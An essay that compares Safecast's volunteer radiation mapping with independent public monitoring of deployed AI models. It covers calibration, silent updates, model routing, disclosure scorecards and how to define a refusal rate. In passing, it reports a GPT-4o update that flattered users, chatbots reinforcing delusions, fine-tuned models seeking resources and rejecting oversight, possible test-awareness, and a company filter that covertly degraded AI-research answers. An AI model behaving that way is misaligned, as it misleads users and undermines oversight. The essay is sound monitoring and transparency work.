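# Lessons from citizen radiation mapping for independent public monitoring of deployed AI models

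## Background: volunteer radiation mapping and deployed AI models

Safecast is an international volunteer network that measures radiation and puts every reading in the public domain. It began after the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan in March 2011, when many people could not find measurements they trusted and a group of engineers and hobbyists started building their own meters. The network is still collecting data fifteen years later. People who use artificial intelligence (AI) models are in a partly similar position, because much of what they know about how a chatbot behaves comes from the company that sells it or from a government institute that tested it with the company's cooperation. Whether volunteers could measure AI models as Safecast measures radiation depends on how each is measured, and radiation is much simpler to measure.

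### What a Geiger counter counts

Radiation from unstable atoms can knock electrons off other atoms, a process called ionisation. A Geiger counter detects this radiation with a sealed tube of gas that has a wire down the middle. *What is a Geiger Counter?*, an explainer from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, says that radiation entering the tube frees an electron from a gas atom, and that the wire attracts electrons, which ionise more atoms along the way and produce a current in the wire. The instrument adds up these pulses of current and displays counts per minute (CPM). Every pulse looks the same, so the count doesn't show the radiation's source, type or energy.

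A counter always registers some natural background radiation from soil, granite, radon gas and the sun. The regulator puts this background at anywhere from 5 to 60 CPM or more, depending on the elevation and the counter. The reading varies even when the counter doesn't move, and the random part of that variation is typically about the square root of the count. A counter that registers 36 pulses in a minute could easily have registered 30 or 42, an uncertainty of about 17%. Over ten minutes, with about 360 pulses, the uncertainty falls to about 5%.

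Somebody worried about their health wants to know a different quantity, the dose, which is the energy that radiation deposits in the body, weighted for the harm it does. Dose is measured in sieverts, and dose rates near Fukushima are usually given in microsieverts per hour (µSv/h). No universal factor converts counts to dose. The Health Physics Society's *Is there a way to convert a radiation reading on a meter* explains that technicians usually calibrate a detector by placing it in radiation of a known type, energy and dose rate and recording the count rate. The resulting conversion factor applies to that detector and that kind of radiation.

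In 2021, answering a reader's question for the Health Physics Society, the health physicist P. Andrew Karam compared the problem to guessing the weight of a pile of objects by counting them. That works if every object is a marble, but not if the pile also holds sand, pebbles and a rock. Karam then switched on several detectors in one Brooklyn apartment. The Geiger counter showed 40 to 60 counts per minute in most of the apartment, while the largest of the sodium iodide detectors, which are more sensitive to gamma rays, showed 5,000.

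### Why one street differs from the next

Places at the same distance from the Fukushima Daiichi reactors could receive very different amounts of radioactive caesium, depending on wind and rain. *Spatial pattern of plutonium and radiocaesium contamination released during the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant disaster* traces the heavy contamination northwest of the plant to a plume that the wind carried that way on 15 March 2011, just before rain brought it down. A release on 20 March drifted south and met rain over the Tokyo area.

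Smaller differences developed later as water and dirt moved. Contaminated leaves and soil collect in gutters and roadside ditches and raise the dose rate around them, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment. The road surface also matters. *Detailed Distribution Map of Absorbed Dose Rate in Air in Tokatsu Area* (Inoue, Arai and colleagues, 2017) describes a 669 km car survey of six cities next to Tokyo in June 2015, with a reading taken every 30 seconds. In Kashiwa, one of the six, the highest reading was about six times the lowest (roughly 0.15 against 0.025 µSv/h, using the paper's conversion factor). The highest reading came from the crossing of two national roads, whose porous asphalt drains well but clogs with dust. Caesium had stuck to the dust in the top centimetre. Rain had washed most of the caesium off local roads, which have denser asphalt and drainage ditches. A government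 survey from the air in September 2011 had found a fairly even spread over most of the same area, so by 2015 a map could be out of date as well as too coarse.

### How Safecast began

The earthquake and tsunami of 11 March put 23 of Fukushima Prefecture's 24 fixed monitoring posts out of action, according to *Emergency Response Measures Primarily Implemented outside the Fukushima Dai-ichi Nuclear Power Station*, a chapter of the Japanese government's accident investigation. The tsunami swept four away and cut the data line of a fifth, and the other eighteen could not transmit because backup power failed at a relay station. Crews went out in monitoring cars the next morning and met caved-in roads, flat tyres and fuel shortages, but they did get readings, including 330 µSv/h in the town of Namie on the night of 15 March. The nuclear safety agency at first published only the data it thought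 well enough summarised, and some measurements from 11 to 15 March were not published until 3 June.

Official data existed, but they were few, late and hard to find. Brown (2016), in *Safecast*, a conference talk by the network's lead researcher, described an "information vacuum" from the point of view of average citizens, which seems about right. Others besides Safecast also tried to fill the gap. Abe (2014), in *Safecast or the Production of Collective Intelligence on Radiation Risks after 3.11*, notes that somebody was broadcasting Geiger counter readings over the internet by 13 March, while the education and science ministry was slow to put its own radiation maps online.

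Safecast's own history begins with an email thread on the day of the earthquake between Sean Bonner in Los Angeles, Pieter Franken in Tokyo and Joi Ito, who divided his time between Boston, Dubai and Tokyo. They wanted to get Geiger counters to friends and family. Shops sold out almost immediately, so the discussion moved from buying counters to building them. Dan Sythe, whose company International Medcom made Geiger counters, joined in, as did a web studio in Portland, Oregon, that was building a site to map published radiation figures. The map revealed obvious gaps in the data. On 15 April several of the group met in person for the first time, and that weekend Ray Ozzie, a former senior executive at Microsoft, suggested strapping a Geiger counter to a car.

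Make's *Drive-By Science*, a first-person account from 2012, describes a crude first attempt in which a volunteer named Dave Kell set off with a counter, an iPhone and instructions to stop every so often and photograph the display. The phone recorded the location, and somebody typed in the readings afterwards. A team from Keio University improved on this by taping the counter to the car window and taking a picture every five minutes. Meanwhile, volunteers at Tokyo Hackerspace, a shared workshop, spent a week soldering together the first bGeigie, named after the bento lunchbox that its case resembles. Its weatherproof box was mounted on the outside of the car and held a Geiger counter and a GPS module. A cable connected it to a laptop that logged a reading every five seconds.

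Four volunteers took it to the city of Koriyama, in Fukushima Prefecture, on 23 April, according to Safecast's report at the time, though a later post dates the trip to 24 April. They recorded close to 5,000 points in six and a half hours, or about one every five seconds. Radiation levels in the air were 1.2 to 2 µSv/h, compared with 0.089 µSv/h in a Los Angeles neighbourhood the same weekend. Readings in Koriyama were 20 to 30 µSv/h on pavements, 5 to 10 on soil, and more than 50 at one spot near a kindergarten playground.

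The volunteers' readings for pavement and soil are not comparable with an official gamma dose rate. They calculated µSv/h by dividing CPM by 350, but their counters also registered alpha and beta particles, which matter much more close to a contaminated surface. This is the problem Karam illustrated with a pile of marbles and sand. Safecast pointed out in its post that the readings included alpha and beta, and that its volunteers were not radiation experts. The air readings are more reliable, since three Medcom counters and one from another maker agreed on them.

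The drives did establish how much radiation levels varied. The Japan Times reported that volunteers found radically different readings even between streets, and concluded that the government's city averages were far from sufficient for judging whether an area was safe. Even a correct average can be of little use to a parent who needs to know the level at a specific spot their child walks past.

### From a few boxes to an open map

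Safecast built about 70 of the early devices in 2011, according to its *20 million!* (2014). The labour each one took limited how many people could take part. The bGeigie Nano, released in 2013 as a kit for volunteers to buy and solder themselves, removed that limit. *Characterization of the “bGeigie Nano” instrument used in Citizen Science dose-rate monitoring* (2023), by specialists at the Czech and German radiation protection agencies, describes it as a thin-window Geiger tube with a GPS receiver and data storage in a sturdy plastic case. Safecast rates it as accurate to within 15%. Owners had built more than 1,500 by August 2017, according to *The Safecast Report* (Brown, Franken and colleagues, 2017).

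Two design choices matter for the comparison with AI. First, the system stores the raw reading, in counts per minute, and converts it to µSv/h only when it draws the map, as Safecast's *About Calibration and the bGeigie Nano* explains. If somebody later finds a better conversion factor, they can apply it to the whole record. Second, anyone may download the data and use them for any purpose, so a critic can redo the map without asking permission. Volunteers choose where to measure.

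Safecast collected its first million readings in seven months, by October 2011. Brown and colleagues reported a total of over 75 million in August 2017. According to Safecast's *200 million datapoints!* (2023), the count passed 150 million in mid-2020 and 200 million in February 2023, with about 25 million added in 2022. The newest figure, 262,981,568, comes from an undated running counter on Safecast's home page. That counter covers "environmental measurements", so it may include air quality readings.

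These totals are impressive but slightly overstate the coverage, since a car that logs every five seconds produces 720 readings an hour, many of them taken close together. The volunteers' persistence is perhaps more remarkable. Writing in *Safecast* on the fifteenth anniversary of the earthquake, Bonner (2026) described a dataset collected almost entirely by volunteers who pay their own costs.

### How an AI model reaches the public

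A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to calculate which piece of text is likely to come next. Nobody outside the company that owns a commercial model has direct access to its weights. Most people use the model through a chatbot on a website or in an app. Software developers use a programming interface (API) that lets their own programs send text to the model and receive text back, usually for a fee that depends on the length of the text.

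The same weights can behave differently in a chatbot than through an API. A chatbot normally runs with a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the company places before the user's messages and that the user usually cannot see. The company may also add filters that block certain requests or answers, a web search tool, and a memory of earlier conversations. A developer who uses the API typically writes the system prompt and gets fewer of these additions. The term "deployed model" covers the model and everything added to it in the version people use.

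An API request goes to an endpoint, an address where a provider answers requests for a named model. The name may be a snapshot, which refers to one fixed version, or an alias, whose underlying version can change. In 2024, for instance, OpenAI offered a snapshot called gpt-4o-2024-08-06 and an alias called gpt-4o. Programs that requested the alias got an earlier version until OpenAI switched the alias to the August version, and their owners did not have to change any code. Chatbot users generally cannot choose a snapshot.

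Some developers publish their models' weights. Other companies, known as inference hosts, run these open-weight models on their own machines and sell access. Hosts use different software and settings, and some store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory, which can change the answers. A dozen endpoints may therefore offer a model under the same name but behave differently.

Even a single endpoint will often answer the same prompt in different ways. At each step the model assigns a score to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software usually picks one at random, with odds that depend on the scores. If token i has score z_i, its probability is

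p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is a setting called temperature. Suppose that only two tokens are in play, with scores of 2 and 1. At T = 1 the software picks the first about 73% of the time, and at T = 0.5 about 88%. One different token early on can send the rest of the answer down another path. Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the top score, but small variations can survive even that. Computers round numbers as they add them, the order of the additions can depend on how many other requests the server is handling, and a near-tie can tip either way. In a chatbot, the date, the user's history or a company's experiment on some of its users can alter the answer too.

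One screenshot of a strange answer is weak evidence, as are a few seconds of clicking from a Geiger counter. Repetition helps in both cases. A radiation volunteer can use the square-root rule to predict the scatter in a given count, but no equivalent rule exists for the content of a model's answers, so testers have to measure the scatter for each prompt.

### Official evaluations and the reasons for doubt

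Official data on AI models come mainly from system cards and government tests. A company publishes a system card when it releases a model. The card contains results from the company's own tests, such as how often the model refuses dangerous requests or how well it can carry out a cyberattack. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also test models. In November 2024, the British institute and its American counterpart published the results of joint tests they had run on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Such institutes have expertise and access that volunteers lack, though the access generally depends on the company's agreement.

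People have several reasons to doubt that these results describe the models they use. One is that the tested version may differ from the one available to the public. In April 2025, Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high ranking on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Meta had earned that ranking with an experimental variant tuned for conversation, and it released the weights of a different version.

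Deployed models also change after testing. Later the same month, OpenAI updated the GPT-4o model inside ChatGPT, and users found that it had begun to flatter them and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its pre-launch checks had looked broadly fine, but the company acknowledged that they had not included a specific test for such flattery.

A third case is closer to the problem of city averages. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults in Anthropic's serving systems made some of Claude's answers worse. The faults affected only some requests, so one user could get worse answers for a week while another noticed nothing. The company's routine evaluations did not detect the problems users were reporting.

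Outsiders had no independent series of measurements to compare with the official results, and complaints on social media are a poor substitute. The official results may still have been accurate, just as the prefecture's one surviving monitoring post may have been accurate for the place where it stood.

The testable question for AI is whether many outsiders with no special access could produce readings that sceptics inside and outside the company running the model would accept, and keep doing so for years. Sceptics inside the company will suspect that volunteers chose prompts to embarrass it, while those outside will suspect that the company recognised the test and gave it special treatment. The attempt would fail if two volunteers sent the same prompts to the same endpoint in the same hour and their results differed by more than the change they hoped to detect. It would also fail if the readings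 were sound but the volunteers stopped taking them after a year.

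## Deciding what to measure in an AI service

Two Safecast volunteers who get different readings on the same street corner at least agree on what they are trying to measure. Dose rate is a single physical quantity, and regulators, reactor operators and physicists in other countries all express it in the same unit. That unit is based on the sievert, which includes a judgement about harm, but experts settled that judgement long before the Fukushima accident. If the volunteers' readings differ, at least one of their meters needs correcting.

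Model behaviour has no standard unit of measurement. People complain that a chatbot has become lazy, preachy or sycophantic (inclined to flatter). To turn such a complaint into a number, a tester must choose prompts, settings and a rule for scoring the answers. Another tester who chooses differently measures a different quantity, even if both call it "sycophancy", and neither is necessarily wrong.

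Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compares detecting drift with weighing. Technicians check a laboratory scale by weighing one object twice and by weighing a standard 100-gram weight. AI models have no such standard, so Kaplan made a substitute by fine-tuning (further training) two small open-weight models on medical advice, a known share of which was harmful. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, the clearest shifts were in how far the model sought resources for itself and whether it accepted human oversight, but the overall score did not move. A volunteer network that published only one overall number for each model, as a radiation map does for each place, could miss a real change in the same way.

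### Change, behaviour and safety

Volunteers in a monitoring network can find out whether an AI service has changed and how it scores on a stated behaviour. They can't determine whether it is safe, though their readings may help people who are trying to.

Change is the easiest to establish because nobody has to decide whether an answer is good. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, call an endpoint stable if repeatedly sending it a fixed set of prompts under fixed settings keeps producing the same mix, or distribution, of answers. Their system sends 800 short requests for each reading, typically every few hours, and compares the mix with an earlier one using statistics that a later section explains. In trials on a model they ran themselves, they changed the model version, lowered the numerical precision or changed the serving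 software, and the next reading detected each change.

Detecting a change does little to show whether users should care about it. In December 2025 the system flagged a model at an inference host called Parasail, whose staff confirmed that they had switched hardware providers after a machine failed. The alarm was correct, but the change may not have mattered to most of Parasail's customers.

To find out whether a service refuses more often or flatters more, volunteers need a probe set (a fixed list of prompts sent repeatedly) and a written scoring rule. The result applies only to those prompts and settings, but it may still be very useful if people who quote it don't treat it as describing everything the model does.

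Safety also depends on who uses the model, what they use it for and which harms the probes miss. A model may also behave differently when a question looks like a test. Kaplan found no sign that this had affected the results but could not rule it out. One of the two models in the study could reason step by step before answering. When it did, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice it was trained on was harmful. With reasoning turned off, it behaved worse as the harmful share grew. A volunteer who tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed the problem.

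A dose rate alone doesn't show whether a street is safe, because safety also depends on how long people spend there and how much risk they accept. But radiation scientists have decades of research relating dose to illness, while there is no agreed way to convert a model's refusal rate into an amount of harm.

### What can change behind a model's name

Volunteers also have to decide which part of the service to observe. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) divides changes to deployed models into those that affect the model itself, those that affect the system around it, and those that make the chatbot and the API differ. It uses the term "silent update" for a change that materially affects users but is not publicly disclosed.

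The most obvious change is a new set of weights. The Chinese developer DeepSeek served ten successive releases under one alias, deepseek-chat. Its *Change Log* (2026) dates the first to 17 May 2024 and the last to 1 December 2025, with two a week apart in September 2025. DeepSeek announced these updates, but developers who used the alias and never read the log would have been comparing ten models under one name. In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the alias at another model and said that it would retire the name in July. DeepSeek redirects the successor names too. Since September, requests for deepseek-v4-flash have gone to a newer model, V4.1 Flash.

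Users often can't find out which numerical precision an inference host uses. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a format called MXFP4, while another host, Groq, serves the same weights at a precision it does not disclose. Differences between hosts can be large, whatever their cause. When Leshin and colleagues monitored the open-weight model Kimi K2 in November 2025, nearly every reading from the host DeepInfra counted as a change, while the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, showed no changes.

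The software around the model can also make answers worse. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about the company's programming tool to three changes, none of which touched the weights:

- On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium.
- On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions.
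- On 16 April it added an instruction to the system prompt that told the model to keep its replies short. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop from this kind of wording.

The API was unaffected throughout, so volunteers who monitored only the API would have correctly reported no change. At first, Anthropic struggled to distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problems.

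Filters are even harder to observe because they may act on only a few topics. Anthropic stated in the system card for its Fable and Mythos models that it would detect requests about developing frontier language models and limit the model's effectiveness on them without telling the user. A general probe set would almost certainly have missed this restriction. Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the company reversed the policy in June 2026 after an outcry and said that flagged requests would visibly fall back to an older model.

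A service may also route a request to another model. In 2025 The Decoder reported that OpenAI was testing a system in ChatGPT that could send individual messages on "sensitive or emotional topics" to a stricter model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* describes a similar system for Opus 5 and 5.5, in which a narrow set of higher-risk requests go to a less capable model or are blocked. Volunteers who send one probe about cooking and another about self-harm may therefore be measuring two models.

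Whether a model is tested through the chatbot or the API can decide the result. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, using another AI model to play a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. For the chatbot half, research assistants copied each message into ChatGPT by hand. For the other half, they used API names that OpenAI offers for studying the chatbot's behaviour. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, through the API as in the chatbot. It also suggested outside help 40 times as often in the chatbot. With ChatGPT-5, the difference was smaller and in the opposite direction.

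The API results also changed over time. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for ChatGPT-5 with an August run of the same 14 opening prompts. Harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour in August, but much less common than helpful behaviour in October. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but a reversal that large is hard to attribute to chance.

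For a network that wants to know what the public experiences, the chatbot is the right thing to measure, even though the API is cheaper and easier to automate. Many volunteers could share the copying and pasting that makes chatbot studies laborious. Whichever the network measures, it should label each reading with the interface, the settings and the date as well as the model's name.

### The missing link between evaluations and served models

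Volunteers could repeat some of the tests in a company's system card and compare their results with the published ones, but they would first need to know that the card describes the model they are testing. Abraham and Bucknall built the Silent Updates Scorecard to find out whether companies disclose enough for an outsider to know this.

The scorecard has 29 questions about version names, change logs, differences between chatbot and API, the retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and support for outside monitoring. Abraham and Bucknall applied it to nine companies that serve their own models, and used four other questions for seven inference hosts. One person did the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access, and backed the scores with more than 270 rows of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score but did not rescore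 the companies.

The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37, or 44.4%. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, followed by Cohere (22), Anthropic (20) and Google (18). xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek each scored 15, AI21 scored 12 and Meta 8. The answers to individual questions are more informative than these totals, which combine safety evaluations with things like how much notice a company gives before it retires a model.

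| What the company does | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Offers model names that include a version or date | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Compares safety between versions | 6 |
| Documents a snapshot name that users can request | 5 |
| Permits outside benchmarking in its terms | 3 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 (in part) |
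| Lets outsiders trace an API response to an evaluation | 0 |
| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 |

Most of these companies publish safety evaluations, but outsiders can't tie the results to a particular deployed model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, for example, gives results for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while the API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. The card does not identify which snapshot produced the results.

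Anthropic came closest, stating in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which users can request by name. Abraham and Bucknall gave only partial credit because some of the results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Even with a perfect label, the model name in an API response would still be the company's own statement, and Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to verify that the weights, system prompt and filters behind it match those in the evaluation.

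Chatbot users know even less, because none of the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API disclose which snapshot the chatbot is running. Eight of the nine companies keep a change log, but the logs cover launches and prices better than changes in behaviour. Only three or four describe behaviour changes in existing models (the paper gives both figures), and two flag changes relevant to safety.

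Six of the seven hosts met three of the four criteria, and Fireworks AI met two. Only Together AI disclosed numerical precision. Replicate keeps old versions available and identifies each deployment by a hash, a code computed from the deployment's contents that changes if the contents do. This suggests that companies could label their models much more precisely than they do, though a user would still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

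The scorecard measures what companies disclose, so it can't show how often they make silent updates, and a low score is not evidence of misconduct. A second rater might have scored some questions differently. Companies also change their documentation, and Meta's API was only partly open during the study. But a difference of a few points wouldn't change the main finding, since Abraham and Bucknall searched for counterexamples to each zero and recorded the near misses.

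A radiation volunteer can hold a meter next to an official monitoring post and compare the two readings. But someone who repeats a test from a system card and gets a different result can't tell whether the company's figure was wrong, the company tested a different snapshot of the model, or a filter affected the result. Volunteers would do better to run their own baseline tests on a service and compare later results with those.

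### What the 2023 study of GPT-4 measured

The best-known attempt to measure change in a deployed model shows how much the results depend on the choice of test. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI offered both versions of each model as snapshots, so the researchers knew that the models had changed and wanted to know how.

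The researchers tested each version on four kinds of task. The result that made headlines came from 500 questions asking whether a number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4 had also stopped showing its working, and its average answer shrank from 821 characters to about 4. On 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, GPT-4 answered 21% in March and 5% in June. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as delivered and passed the tests fell from 52% to 10%. Scores on visual puzzles barely changed.

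Many people took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University made the most important objection in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They distinguished a model's capability, which is what it can do, from its behaviour, which is what it does in response to a particular prompt. Companies often change behaviour cheaply through fine-tuning, which can suppress an ability without removing it.

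They also noticed that all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". Neither was really checking for divisors. The apparent collapse in mathematical ability was mostly a change in the model's default guess.

Chen and colleagues later expanded the study to eight tasks and added 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy on the mixed set fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. A model that called every number composite would score 50% on that set, so the June result fits the objection well. The March result fits less well, since 84% is far too high for a model that nearly always answered "prime". The choice of composites may explain this, because Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded any number with a factor below 30, which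 removed giveaways such as an even last digit. Both groups were testing whether GPT-4 could recognise primes, but they seem to have measured different things.

The programming result is an even better example, because rescoring the same answers turned a decline into an improvement. By June, GPT-4 had started to wrap its code in formatting marks, which the automatic checker rejected, and its score fell to 10%. When Chen and colleagues stripped out everything but the code, the score rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. The fall would have mattered to a programmer whose software fed GPT-4's answers straight into another program, but someone who copied the code by hand would have seen an improvement.

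The critics were right that the study did not show that the models had lost ability, and the researchers did not really disagree. One of them, James Zou, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. But the finding that their behaviour had changed still held. On a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers differed between the March and June versions. When Chen and colleagues ran the same version twice, only 2.8% of answers differed for March and 7.0% for June.

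Volunteers should therefore report behaviour and leave claims about ability to people who can try many prompts. They lose little by this. As AI as Normal Technology points out, knowing that a model still has an ability is little comfort to a user whose usual prompts have stopped working. A probe set should also contain questions with different right answers, so that a model can't raise or lower its score just by switching which answer it guesses. In an October 2023 talk, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) listed prompt sensitivity and construct validity among the hard problems in evaluating language models. Prompt sensitivity means that a result may come from the wording of the prompt rather than from the model. Construct validity is whether a test measures what its name suggests, which the test using 500 primes did not.

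### From a worry to a defined quantity

Suppose members of a patients' group believe a chatbot "refuses more medical questions than it used to". Volunteers checking this claim first have to decide which version of the chatbot to test. If the members use the free version, the volunteers should test that, in new accounts with memory switched off and with the web search and reasoning settings that most members have. Testing through the API would be easier, but it wouldn't measure the service the members use.

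They then need to define "medical questions". They might write a fixed set of 40 based on what members ask, such as whether two common medicines interact, what a blood test result means, or whether a symptom can wait until morning. One wording of each may not be enough, given how sensitive models are to phrasing. Kaplan used 30 questions for each of two behaviours and wrote six versions of every question. Answers to paraphrases tend to resemble each other, so six versions of one question provide less information than six separate questions. Kaplan therefore treated the question as the unit when calculating uncertainty.

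The volunteers should also include some requests that a responsible service should decline, such as how to obtain opioids without a prescription, and score them separately. If refusals rise only on these requests, the company has probably improved its safeguards, but a rise across all requests would give the members' complaint some support.

"Refuses" is the hardest word to define. Many answers to medical questions give the information and add that the user should see a doctor, and one volunteer might count that as a refusal while another would not. A written rule could sort every reply into one of four categories:

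- **Answered:** the reply gives the specific information requested, with or without advice to see a doctor.
- **Partly answered:** it gives general information but leaves out the specific point.
- **Refused:** it gives none of the information requested, or the service shows a block message.
- **Failed:** the service timed out or returned an error.

The refusal rate is then

refusal rate = refused / (answered + partly answered + refused)

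If the volunteers ask each of the 40 questions five times, they collect 200 replies. Suppose 4 fail and are excluded, 49 are refusals and 20 are partial answers. The refusal rate is 49/196, or 25%. If they also counted partial answers as refusals, it would be 69/196, or 35%. That ten-point difference comes entirely from the rule, so they have to set the rule before they see any results and apply it every time. Kaplan made the stricter choice on the two behaviours with intermediate answers, and counted hedged or conditional replies with the bad ones.

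People can apply the same written rule differently. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, human graders scored the strength of eight behaviours from 1 to 3. Their scores for individual behaviours had a correlation of only 0.41, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The researchers thought that more training and fewer, non-overlapping categories would have helped. Volunteers should agree more often on whether a reply contains the requested information, because that is a narrower question than how strongly it escalates somebody's delusion, but they would need to check.

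They should also keep the full text of every reply, which is the raw reading, for the same reason that Safecast stores counts per minute. If they later find that the scoring rule handles partial answers badly, they can rescore the series. Because Chen and colleagues released their data, Narayanan and Kapoor could read the answers and see that GPT-4 had listed the possible divisors without testing them.

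The patients' group could then publish a statement such as "In March, 25% of the free chatbot's replies to our 40 ordinary medical questions were refusals, up from 15% in January. We used the default settings both times." The company could dispute the choice of questions, but it could also check the result by sending the same 40 and counting the refusals. To interpret the ten-point rise, the volunteers need to know how much the rate varies when nothing has changed.

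## Building and calibrating a shared test

Two readings may differ because conditions changed between them or because the instruments don't match. Safecast got its instruments to match closely by having volunteers build them to the same design, and it left volunteers as little as possible to write down or calculate. A network that tests AI models could copy most of this approach, but it would have nothing as dependable as a radioactive source to calibrate against.

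### One kit for every volunteer

Volunteers solder the bGeigie Nano together from a kit, and Safecast publishes the circuit diagrams so that people can also buy the parts separately. But the parts that most affect the reading come ready-made. According to Safecast's calibration statement, the high-voltage supply comes from International Medcom, and the factory tests every board. The sensor is the LND 7317, a flat, round "pancake" Geiger tube whose performance is well understood. A badly soldered meter probably won't work at all, which does less harm to the map than a meter that reads 20% low.

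Safecast also designed the Nano to log the time and coordinates with each five-second reading, so volunteers don't have to write anything down. At ordinary background levels the tube registers only one to four counts in five seconds, according to *Response of the bGeigie Nano and CzechRad Monitors to Secondary Cosmic Radiation* (2024), a paper by specialists in Prague and at Hirosaki University in Japan. The map therefore shows one-minute averages, but the memory card keeps every five-second count.

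A network that had standardised only the Geiger tube would still have had to reconcile differing readings. Morosh, Röttger and colleagues (2021), in *Investigation into the performance of dose rate measurement instruments*, tested 18 types of meter used in volunteer networks, mostly four of each, at European metrology laboratories. Two of the types, the bGeigie Nano and the Inspector Alert, contain the same tube, the LND 7317. The paper does not identify which product gave which result, but in an outdoor test with weak radioactive sources, one of these two types read too low, while the other was about right for caesium and too high for cobalt and radium.

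### What the laboratory tests cover

Safecast says the Nano is typically accurate to within 10%, and to within 15% at worst, for gamma rays from caesium-137, the main source of gamma radiation from the accident. Units have been tested at QualTek in the United States, the Jülich Research Centre in Germany, the International Atomic Energy Agency's laboratory in Austria and the AIST institute in Japan. Walsh, Kelleher and Currivan (2019), in *Assessment of Safecast bGeigie Nano Monitor*, tested it for Ireland's Environmental Protection Agency and found it very accurate between 5 and 900 µSv/h. The display took up to a minute to settle after the dose rate changed. A car at 40 km/h covers about 670 metres in a minute, compared with about 55 metres during one five-second count.

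These results are reassuring for places with serious contamination. They are less informative about most of the map, because 5 µSv/h is more than fifty times an ordinary background reading, and the lowest dose rate in the Jülich test was 10 µSv/h. Near background, much of the reading doesn't come from the ground. The preprint of *Response of the bGeigie Nano and CzechRad Monitors to Secondary Cosmic Radiation* describes a Nano that crossed the Pacific by boat and recorded an average of about 0.054 µSv/h, most of it from cosmic rays and roughly 0.01 from the meter's own noise. On land, then, cosmic rays and meter noise could account for more than half of a reading of 0.09 µSv/h.

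Morosh and colleagues found that none of the 18 meter types fully met the international standards for dose rate meters. The worst fault, which all of them shared, was that their sensitivity depended heavily on the energy of the radiation. At low energies, one type read up to 11 times too high relative to its reading for caesium. Yet all but one type clearly registered an increase of about 0.06 µSv/h, roughly the size of the natural background. These cheap meters were much better at showing that radiation had risen than at giving the exact dose. Similarly, a cheap test for AI models may well be much better at showing that a model's behaviour has changed than at measuring that behaviour exactly.

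The reading can also depend on which way a volunteer points the meter. At Jülich, technicians put a Nano in a narrow beam from a caesium source. The meter registered 361 counts per minute for each µSv/h with the tube facing the beam, and 238 with the tube edge-on. Both the preprint and the peer-reviewed version of *Response of the bGeigie Nano and CzechRad Monitors to Secondary Cosmic Radiation* give the ratio of these figures as 1.60, but 361 divided by 238 is 1.52.

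Neither ratio applies in the street, where the radiation comes from a wide area of ground. Morosh and colleagues tested four types of meter outdoors, including one of the two with the Nano's tube, and found no significant difference between holding them upright and flat. For cosmic rays, however, preliminary measurements above a lake in 2024 showed that an upright meter was only about 71% as sensitive as a flat one, which is why the specialists recommend holding it upright.

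### From counts to microsieverts

Safecast's software converts counts into a dose rate by dividing by 334:

dose rate in µSv/h = counts per minute / 334

Thirty counts in a minute therefore gives 0.09 µSv/h, with a counting error of 18% by the square-root rule. If the volunteer leaves the meter in place for an hour and the rate stays the same, it registers 1,800 counts and the error drops to 2.4%.

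Counting for longer reduces the counting error, but not the differences between meters. *Response of the bGeigie Nano and CzechRad Monitors to Secondary Cosmic Radiation* reports a variation of about 4% (one standard deviation) between individual Nanos. At 30 counts per minute, the counting error also falls to about 4% after some 20 minutes. After that, adding a second meter would help more than counting for longer with the first. Neither would correct an error in the conversion factor of 334.

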